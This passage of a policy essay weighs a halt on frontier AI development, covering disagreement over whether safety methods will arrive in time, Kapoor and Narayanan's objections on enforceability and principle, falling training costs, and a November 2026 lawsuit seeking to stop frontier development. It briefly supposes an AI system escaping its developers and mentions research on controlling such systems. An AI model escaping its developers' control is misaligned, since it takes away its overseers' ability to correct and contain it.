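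Few people who disagree with Bensinger and colleagues claim to have a method that would work today, and Christiano does not. The two sides mostly disagree about whether better methods will arrive, perhaps with AI's help, before the systems do, and whether developers would wait for those methods. The voluntary pauses of 2026 suggest that developers will wait only a few weeks, far less than Bensinger and colleagues think necessary.

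The most common reply is that nobody could enforce a ban. Kapoor and Narayanan discussed this in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026, after the writer Derek Thompson had argued that AI develops dangerous abilities that surprise even its makers, which justifies extraordinary government action. They concede that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, since an attacker can do harm without reorganising a company. But they think restrictions on AI would keep eroding, because the main techniques for building it are widely known and hostile states can catch up within months. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain.

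If the cost of training a given model halves every year, a run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $31 million in five years, and many more organisations will be able to afford it. A ban would therefore become harder to enforce. This is a strong objection to relying on a permanent ban, but a weaker one to a halt of several years, during which the most advanced training would still need rare and very large data centres.

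Kapoor and Narayanan also object on principle. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal democratic processes. A ban on frontier development would act on anticipated harm. Whether it would restrict people who are not directly responsible depends on the danger, since developers are not directly responsible for a terrorist's misuse of their model but would be responsible for a system that escaped from them.

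A ban can also be pursued through normal processes. On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices, and they cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). Even a complete victory would bind only the defendants, so developers in other countries could carry on.

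A halt would still require much of the work it is supposed to replace. Existing models would need protection from thieves who would ignore the halt, and governments would need ways to check that nobody was secretly training new ones. Unless the halt were permanent, someone would also have to judge when it was safe to resume, and without research on control they would have little more evidence than they do now.
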